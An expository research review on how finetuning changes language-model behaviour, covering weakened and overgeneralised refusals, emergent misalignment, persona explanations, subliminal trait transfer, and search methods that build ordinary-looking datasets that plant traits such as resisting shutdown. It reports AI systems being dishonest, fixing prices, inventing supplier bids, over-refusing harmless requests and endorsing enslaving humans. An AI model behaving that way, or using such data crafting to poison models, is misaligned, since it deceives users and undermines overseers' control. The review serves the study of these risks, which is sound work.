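### Refusals that weaken after harmless training

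Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and later finetuning can unintentionally undo this. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, reports that finetuning on common, harmless datasets weakened refusals, though less than finetuning on harmful data did. Refusals also fell in the DPO experiments described earlier, but the training data there consisted of unsafe requests.

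One likely reason is that safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) describes. An answer that begins with "I can't" usually continues as a refusal, so safety training can produce refusals by changing only the opening, and later finetuning can undo them the same way. Harmless training examples nearly all have helpful openings. Suppose a model responds to a harmful request by starting a refusal with probability 0.98 and a helpful answer with probability 0.02. If finetuning on harmless examples raises the logit of helpful openings by 4 relative to refusals, and the change carries over to harmful requests, the refusal probability falls to 0.47.

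Qi and colleagues therefore propose a finetuning loss that protects the model's predictions at the early positions. Another approach is to make safety training affect more of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with training in planned stages, and measures how strongly each suppresses unsafe text at every position up to the 128th token. Over the whole answer, staged training suppressed it about three times as strongly in all three models. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with staged training, so the improvement extended beyond the opening.

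### A formula for losing and regaining refusals

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, extend the influence decomposition from single answers to a whole class of answers, such as safe ones. Their alignment score S is the probability that the model's answer belongs to this class. In the simplest case, an answer is one token and K is the identity matrix. One step of SFT then changes the score by

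ΔS ≈ η S(1 − S) [(a − b) · p − S Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) Σbᵢ²]

Here a is the model's distribution over tokens when its answer is aligned, b is its distribution when it is not, and p is the training target. Huang and colleagues call (a − b) · p the driving force, which is positive when the training data resemble the model's aligned answers more than its other answers. They call the rest the rebound force, which depends only on the current model.

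The sum Σaᵢ² measures narrowness and is 1 if the model has a single way to refuse and 0.1 if it has ten equally likely ways. Suppose S is 0.9, the unaligned answers are spread evenly over ten tokens, and the model trains on data that resemble neither group. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step lowers S by 0.008 if there is only one way to refuse, but by 0.0007 if there are ten. This is because SFT lowers each token's logit in proportion to its probability, so it lowers the logit of a single dominant refusal much more than the logit of each of ten rarer ones.

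The "rebound" force moves probability away from whichever answers are currently dominant and narrow. Its formula has no term for the pretrained model, although the name suggests a pull towards it. If the training target equals the model's current predictions, the two forces cancel exactly and nothing changes.

Huang and colleagues also conclude that strongly aligned and strongly misaligned models are both easier to reverse. The formula only partly supports this, because the factor S(1 − S) is small when S is near 0 or 1. If there is a single way to refuse and the alternatives are widely spread, the rebound is roughly proportional to S²(1 − S), which peaks when S is two thirds and approaches zero as S approaches 1.

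The experiments tested the predictions on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each experiment trained a model towards one behaviour and then away from it. The score quickly returned to its baseline, however long the first stage had lasted. This happened when safety training came first and also when models were trained on bad answers before good ones.

The experiment used four sets of refusals, ranging from narrow (a fixed template) to broad (answers in many styles). Models trained on narrower sets lost their refusals faster, even when compared at the same safety level. This also happened when the second stage used only ordinary, harmless instructions, the case that matters most to developers who customize a model. These results suggest training refusals in varied wording as a simple precaution.

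The theory also predicts that a model will relearn a behaviour faster if it once learned it thoroughly, because a and b still reflect the earlier training after the score has returned to normal. Huang and colleagues tested this by taking models whose scores had returned to about the baseline and training them on the original behaviour again. In experiments on safety and on positive or negative sentiment, models with a longer first stage of training relearned faster. A model's current behaviour therefore doesn't fully determine how it will respond to further training, as the effects of training order on unlearning also show.

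Huang and colleagues describe the experiments as consistency evidence because they could not measure the forces in models of this size. But part of the narrowness prediction seems testable. Σaᵢ² is the chance that two sampled refusals match, so researchers could estimate it for opening words and check whether it predicts the speed of the decline better than dataset type does.

### Refusals that spread too far

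Safety training can have the opposite side effect and make a model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* studied this over-refusal by finetuning three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals of harmful requests. As training continued, the models refused more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones that sounded dangerous. By the end, the two larger models gave safe responses to over 90% of the harmful requests, but all three refused more than 20% of the harmless ones.

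The influence decomposition predicts such a spread if K between the two kinds of prompt is large. The study estimated the norm of K during training and found that it stayed high and fairly stable, but we can't tell from a norm whether the influence makes refusal more likely.

Changing K gives a stronger test. Before safety training, the researchers added a contrastive stage that pushed apart the internal representations of harmful and harmless-looking requests, which lowered the norm of K between them. Safety training then used the same data as before. For comparison, they skipped this stage and instead added harmless-looking requests with helpful answers to the safety data. Each cell of the table gives the share of harmless-looking requests that the model answered, then the share of its responses to harmful requests that were safe. The harmless-looking requests in the table come from OR-Bench,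 a benchmark the researchers did not use for training.

| Model | Standard safety training | With helpful examples added | With the contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% / 72% | 69% / 77% | 83% / 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% / 95% | 53% / 95% | 71% / 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% / 93% | 59% / 91% | 85% / 91% |

The contrastive stage reduced over-refusal in every model with little or no loss of safety. This is some of the best evidence for the role of K in finetuning, because intervening on similarity reduced the side effect while the safety data stayed the same. The stage also taught the models which requests were harmful, so lower similarity may not be the only reason over-refusal fell. One drawback was that Llama-3-8B's score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45% to 39%.

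If the two kinds of request are so similar, training on helpful answers to harmless-looking requests should also weaken refusals of harmful ones. The middle column shows no consistent sign of this, since the share of safe responses rose in one model, stayed level in another and fell slightly in the third. The refusals in the same training data may have prevented it. Whenever the model became less likely to refuse a harmful request, the error G on the refusal examples grew and training made refusal more likely again. A developer who later finetunes the model on harmless data alone has no such examples to counteract any weakening of its refusals.

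## Side effects outside the subject of the training data

In the cases so far, side effects mostly spread between similar things, such as invented and real place names, or dangerous requests and requests that only sound dangerous. Finetuning can also change behaviour on subjects that seem unrelated to the training data. Claude Opus 4.7, the deployed model in the first section's opening example, may be such a case.

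The business-skills training that Anthropic dropped for Opus 4.8 also covered robustness against adversarial agents, which are other AI systems that try to cheat or manipulate the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, this training "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". (Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend.)

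### What Anthropic gave up

Opus 4.8 did worse on Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending-machine business for a year. The table shows the final balances at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | High effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $7,971 | $10,937 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5,787 | $2,992 |

Anthropic attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 falling for scams more easily and getting worse deals from other agents. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and accepted prices about twice as high. But Andon Labs found none of the lying it had seen in other recent Claude models, such as false claims to have paid refunds. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors, though less often. When it declined to do so, it tended to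 mention possible punishment in its written reasoning, whereas an older Claude model had mentioned ethics.

The balances probably overstate the effect of the missing training. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and had to condense its memory more than twice as often, which Andon Labs suspects hurt its results. The gap in balances is smaller at high effort, but it also reflects all the other differences between the two models.

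Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of the dishonesty came from this training. Anthropic's short account doesn't describe the experiment behind the discovery or give the size of the effect, and Andon Labs had seen similar deception in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.8 is about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned, but doesn't attribute this improvement in honesty to the removal.

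Opus 4.8 also resists prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads) less well than Opus 4.7. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, strongly suspects that dropping the training against adversarial agents caused this. That seems plausible to me only if the model processes the two kinds of manipulation similarly, and Anthropic doesn't make the connection.

If the training rewarded profit, the optimum explanation would account for dishonesty in business, because a lie that secures a better price earns a higher reward. It wouldn't explain why the model was dishonest on other subjects, where the reward never applied. Anthropic hasn't described the reward or how far the dishonesty spread, so we can't tell from this case which explanation is right. *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that the later Opus 5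 still invented supplier bids and broke truces while setting a record in the simulation.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour after finetuning on one narrow kind of bad answer, is easier to study because researchers choose the data themselves. In 2025, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with insecure code and no warning. On eight selected open questions unrelated to programming, the finetuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave almost none. When the users in the training data said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, finetuning had almost no such effect.

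Kassem and colleagues found a lower rate in a Qwen programming model with 7 billion parameters, which gave harmful or toxic answers to about 4.7% of the evaluation prompts, much the same as the 32-billion-parameter version. The effect differs from the weakened refusals that can follow harmless finetuning, because nobody asks the model for anything harmful. Other researchers have since produced the effect by training on bad medical advice or unpopular aesthetic tastes, and through reinforcement learning in which the model learned to exploit flaws in the grading.

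The apparent size of the effect depends on how it is measured. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single misalignment rate varies with the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and can reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in behaviour. Its benchmark measures how much each of eight behaviours changes from the original model, using models finetuned on matched harmless data as controls. Models with similar overall rates differed considerably in which behaviours had changed, and a model with a low overall rate could still show a large shift in one behaviour.

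*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) calls the effect brittle. Misaligned models seemed to recover almost immediately when trained on a few good examples, but this was mostly an artefact of answer length in the datasets. When the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Other experiments that measure how quickly one stage of training undoes another could have the same problem unless their datasets match in details such as answer length.

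### A persona in the starting model

One popular explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of author, and that finetuning on insecure code selects a malicious one. This would need very few examples if, for example, the odds started at 999 to 1 that the model writes as a helpful programmer rather than a malicious one, and the helpful programmer left an unannounced security hole in 2% of answers and the malicious one in 60%. Each insecure answer would then shift the odds towards the malicious author by a factor of 30. The odds would be about even after two examples and 27 to 1 in favour of the malicious author after three.

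The same calculation accounts for the security class. A malicious author and a benign one would both give insecure code to a student who asks for it, so these examples are not evidence of malice and don't change the odds. The calculation may also explain why most answers remain normal. A careless programmer would write the same insecure code as a malicious one, so theLLM's training data support both possibilities, and a careless programmer would answer unrelated questions normally.

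A model that writes insecure code but behaves well everywhere else would have an equally low finetuning loss. The persona explanation therefore depends on the starting model. This makes it a path explanation in the sense of the first section, even though it doesn't involve the order of the updates.

Researchers have tested it by looking inside the models. Wang and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, a tool that splits a network's activations into features people can interpret, and found features for a "misaligned persona" that could steer the misbehaviour. Chen and colleagues (2025) computed persona vectors:

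v = average activation with an "evil" instruction − average activation with a "kind" one

Narrow finetuning moved the models' activations along such vectors. These steering experiments are good evidence that a direction can cause the behaviour, but weaker evidence for how the behaviour arose, because a model that had become malicious in some other way would presumably also have a direction for malice.

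### A broad solution that costs less

Soligo, Turner and colleagues proposed in 2026 that finetuning produces general misalignment because it is an easier solution than narrow misalignment. To get a narrowly misaligned model to compare with the general one, they added a KL penalty on other subjects. For the same size of parameter change, the general solution reached a lower training loss, and random changes to the parameters damaged it less.

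The two-parameter model from the first section needs only new weights to show the idea. Let g be a parameter for giving bad advice on any subject and n one for bad advice on medicine alone. The pretrained model already has a strong feature for bad advice in general, so g counts three times as much, and the medical training data demand that

3g + n = 10

| Solution | (g, n) | Size of the change | Bad advice on medicine | Bad advice elsewhere |
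|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (3, 1) | 3.2 | 10 | 9 |
| Narrow | (0, 10) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Gradient descent carries 90% of the bad advice over to other subjects, although no training example required this. If the data also include questions on other subjects, with the requirement that 3g = 0, only the narrow solution remains. The KL penalty plays this role in the experiment.

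Although the efficiency explanation is about finished solutions, the preference for the broad solution is an implicit bias, because the size of the change isn't part of the loss. With weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), the preference would become a property of the optimum. I would still be careful with this explanation, because "fit the new data with the smallest change" has already failed for old facts and for image features.

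Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested the role of the training path more directly. They finetuned on one narrow dataset with different learning schedules, hoping to reach different local minima. None of the strong runs combined clearly better behaviour on other subjects with a similar or lower training loss. Soligo and colleagues had shown that narrow solutions exist, but changing the schedule doesn't seem to find them. This counts against explanations that depend on the details of the path. The starting model could still be a cause, because schedules only change what happens after training starts.

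A third group of findings concerns when misalignment appears during training. In 2025, Turner and colleagues trained a very small add-on to a model and saw the direction of its effect rotate sharply within a short stretch of training. Such a sudden change is a feature of the training path, but it doesn't explain why training favors the broad solution. *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of the change.

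Misbehaviour can also look sudden when the model is changing gradually. If the log-odds of a misaligned answer start at −6 and rise by 1 every ten steps, the rate of misaligned answers changes as follows.

| Step | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% |

Even with a constant rate of change, a researcher who tests a few hundred answers would see almost nothing for 20 steps and then a steep climb. This objection doesn't apply to the rotation that Turner and colleagues measured in the parameters.

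### Distance from the training prompts

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that misalignment spreads to prompts according to their similarity to the training data, and that personas are the wrong explanation. They finetuned six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, choosing ones that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before finetuning, they measured the cosine distance between each prompt's activations and the average activations of the training prompts. After finetuning, GPT-5.4 rated the models' answers for evil from 0 to 100.

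Prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. The correlation was only −0.07 in the original models, so the tendency of some prompts to produce worse answers doesn't fully explain the pattern.

The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the ratings. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the ratings within groups of up to 20, and correlated the averages, which removes most of the noise. If the relationship is linear, a correlation of about −0.23 across single prompts would be enough to give −0.73 for groups of 20. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation in each model, although the pattern appeared in many layers. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, open-ended prompts lay closer to the training data, so distance is confounded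 with how open-ended a prompt is.

Changing the format of the data gives firmer evidence, because it is an intervention. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as functions that return the advice, and rewrote insecure code as programming advice. The same content caused less misalignment as code than as advice, with an average drop of 52.5%.

They also checked an earlier claim by Soligo and colleagues (2025) that models misaligned by finetuning on different datasets share one internal direction for misalignment. The next table shows the cosine similarity between these directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

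| Model | Datasets | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

Models trained on data in the same format share the direction, but it mostly doesn't carry over to models trained on data in a different format. When Li and colleagues removed the direction for insecure code from the model trained on medical advice, the model's misalignment increased.

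All this fits the influence decomposition fairly well, since K tends to be larger between prompts with similar hidden vectors. Like Kaplan and colleagues, Li and colleagues measured similarity before finetuning, so the explanation isn't circular. But similarity can't explain the content of the answers. Raising the probability of the tokens in a faulty web script doesn't obviously raise the probability of a sentence about enslaving humanity, however similar the prompts are. The effect must still depend on some feature shared by faulty scripts and hostile sentences, and "malice" is the natural candidate.

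For that reason I find the case against personas less convincing than the case against a single universal direction. Li and colleagues note that distance from the training data affects the behavior of a finetuned model but not that of a model instructed to be evil. This rules out a complete switch of character, but the persona account doesn't require one. A persona could still take over more often in contexts like the training data.

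Zhang and colleagues also found that they could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be after narrow finetuning, using only its activations on the evaluation prompts before that finetuning. They could do this even with activations from the pretrained model, which had not yet learned to act as an assistant. So much of the pattern of misbehaviour seems to be in place before anyone chooses the finetuning data, although neither result shows what would have happened with another starting model.

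### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The training data in emergent misalignment are visibly bad, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that don't mention it. They told a GPT-4.1 nano model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second copy of the model, finetuned on those numbers, then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

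Their theorem gives one reason why this can happen. Let a teacher and a student start from the same parameters, and let the teacher's parameters then change by a small amount Δ_T. On any input, the teacher's output changes by about JΔ_T, where J is the matrix of slopes from the influence decomposition. If the student takes one gradient step to imitate that output, with squared error as the loss, its own change is

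Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

The overlap between the two changes is then

Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖J Δ_T‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input, and moves closer whenever the teacher's output has changed at all. If the teacher got its trait from a gradient step on some other loss, Δ_T points down the slope of that loss, so the student's step lowers that loss too.

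In the two-parameter model, for example, suppose the teacher starts at (0, 0) and training for a high w₁ + w₂ moves it to (1, 1). The student is trained only on the teacher's answer to another question, w₁ + 2w₂, which is 3.

| | Start | End | w₁ + w₂ at the start | w₁ + w₂ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student with the teacher's start | (0, 0) | (0.6, 1.2) | 0 | 1.8 |
| Student with another start | (5, 0) | (4.6, −0.8) | 5 | 3.8 |

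Both students match the teacher exactly on the training question, but w₁ + w₂ rises by most of the teacher's increase in the first student and falls in the second. The difference should be greater in real networks, because two networks with different starting parameters also have different slopes J, so the same numbers would affect unrelated features.

Cloud and colleagues paired teachers and students from different base models, and the trait mostly failed to pass from teacher to student. They also trained a small network on another network's extra outputs for images of pure noise. The newly trained network recognized more than half of the handwritten digits in a test set without training on any images of digits, provided the two networks had started from the same parameters.

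The summary "whatever the data" overstates the theorem, because the overlap can be zero. For example, a student trained only on the teacher's answer for w₁ − w₂ would learn nothing, since that answer is still 0. The theorem also covers only a single small step on the teacher's full output, whereas the language experiments used many steps on sampled, filtered text.

Later work has loosened the requirement of a shared start. Aden-Ali and colleagues (2026) worked with a method called logit-linear selection. It takes an ordinary dataset and keeps the answers y whose probability rises most when a model receives an instruction s to hold the trait:

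score = log p(y | s, x) − log p(y | x)

Suppose each selected answer scores only 0.05, so the instruction makes it 5% more likely. No reader would notice this difference in a single row, but over 150 rows the scores add up to 7.5, which makes the whole dataset about 1,800 times as likely with the instruction as without it. Aden-Ali and colleagues reported that such effects carried over to models with other architectures. This would make sense if different models have learned similar associations between traits and text, which is closer to the persona explanation than to the theorem.

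*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used this method and a related one in a larger search. Both drew on subliminal learning, and both passed on preferences, such as liking academia, more easily than open-ended behaviour. Logit-linear selection produced one dataset for each of eight behaviours, but only four held up in testing. Ye and colleagues caution that the method was designed for preference data and that they had to use a different version.

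### Thousands of datasets to predict

Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, too few to test a theory on. Ye and colleagues set out to produce many more. Each dataset had to cause a chosen behaviour and read like ordinary finetuning data, and its effect could not be apparent to a reader. Their program searched for sets of about 150 questions and answers, finetuned a small Qwen model on each, and used language models as judges to score the results. A second round with stronger judges kept 6,575 of 9,119 candidates. The eight behaviours include resisting shutdown and acting as if it were the nineteenth century. One set of everyday questions with harmless answers produced a model that apologised repeatedly when criticised.

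The stronger judges rated stored answers from the first round of finetuning, so they could correct an earlier judge's mistakes but couldn't rule out chance effects of the training runs. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that some datasets don't produce the same effect when the finetuning is repeated. But they also finetuned five other Qwen and Llama models on every dataset, and 72% of the datasets raised the behaviour in all five. Most of the effects therefore can't be explained by chance in one run or by the choice of starting model. The share of datasets that raised the behaviour in all five models was 53% among those that all three automatic auditors had misjudged, and 84% among those that all three had judged correctly.

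To test whether people can foresee such effects, Ye and colleagues showed 64 of the datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked them to guess which of the eight behaviours a dataset would cause. After excluding participants who failed an attention check, they had 168 guesses from 21 people. Many datasets cause several of the behaviours, so a guess can be scored in two ways.

| | Names any behaviour the dataset causes | Names the intended behaviour |
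|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The scores in the first column overstate everyone's insight, because about 67% of these datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown. A participant who always gave that answer would have scored around 67% and beaten the average researcher. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave it when it missed the intended behaviour. Ye and colleagues suspect that finetuning simply made the small model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had previously answered with disclaimers. The second column is a better measure of insight, and the language model's lead is larger there. However, bigger models weren't reliably better at the task.

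### Can a theory beat a careful reader?

The MNEME tool of Kassem and colleagues analyzes models that have already been finetuned. It runs the original and the finetuned model on about 200 million tokens of general text and learns a shared set of features for their activations. It then measures which features finetuning has strengthened or weakened, and another language model describes them in words. The tool doesn't require the finetuning data, which is useful when a company keeps that data private.

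On models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge, MNEME identified the affected subjects with an accuracy of 92 to 98%, compared with 47% for random choice. For emergent misalignment, Kassem and colleagues report accuracies of 50% in one place and 68.2% in another. Even the higher figure is hard to interpret, because the precision is 100% and the recall equals the accuracy, which can only happen if every category in the test was affected. A tool that flagged everything would then have scored 100%. MNEME also detects side effects only after training, so it can't warn a developer beforehand.

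Persona vectors can help predict which traits a dataset will strengthen. Chen and colleagues compared a dataset's answers with the model's own answers to the same questions, and measured how much further the dataset's answers lay along the vector for a trait. The larger this difference, the more the trait tended to grow during finetuning. However, someone has to choose the trait in advance. Li and colleagues' distances predict which prompts will get worse answers, but only once it is known that the data are harmful. Neither method would obviously help with a dataset of everyday questions that makes a model apologize too much.

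Ye and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether explanations of emergent misalignment also account for their datasets. So for now, the prediction method whose accuracy has been measured best is to have a language model read the training examples, which relies on no theory of training that anyone has written down. The test was harder than predictions in practice would be, because the search had favoured datasets whose side effects such models predict poorly.

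The influence decomposition has a foothold here, though. One of Ye and colleagues' search methods trains a generator to write data, and rewards each example according to how much a single finetuning step on it would raise

log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

where y⁺ is an answer that shows the unwanted behaviour and y⁻ a neutral one. This is a one-step influence of the kind that Ren and Sutherland analyse, used in reverse to design a side effect. The method produced natural-looking datasets whose effects survived full finetuning, so the one-step calculation must contain some information about where a whole run will end.

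This could be measured without new data. For each of the 64 datasets in the study, one could compute this score for all eight behaviours before training and predict the behaviour with the highest score. If the prediction matched the intended behaviour more than 57% of the time, a theory of training would have predicted better than the reader did. The comparison should use a model other than the small Qwen, since the search tuned the data to that one, and it would have to exclude the datasets produced by this search method.
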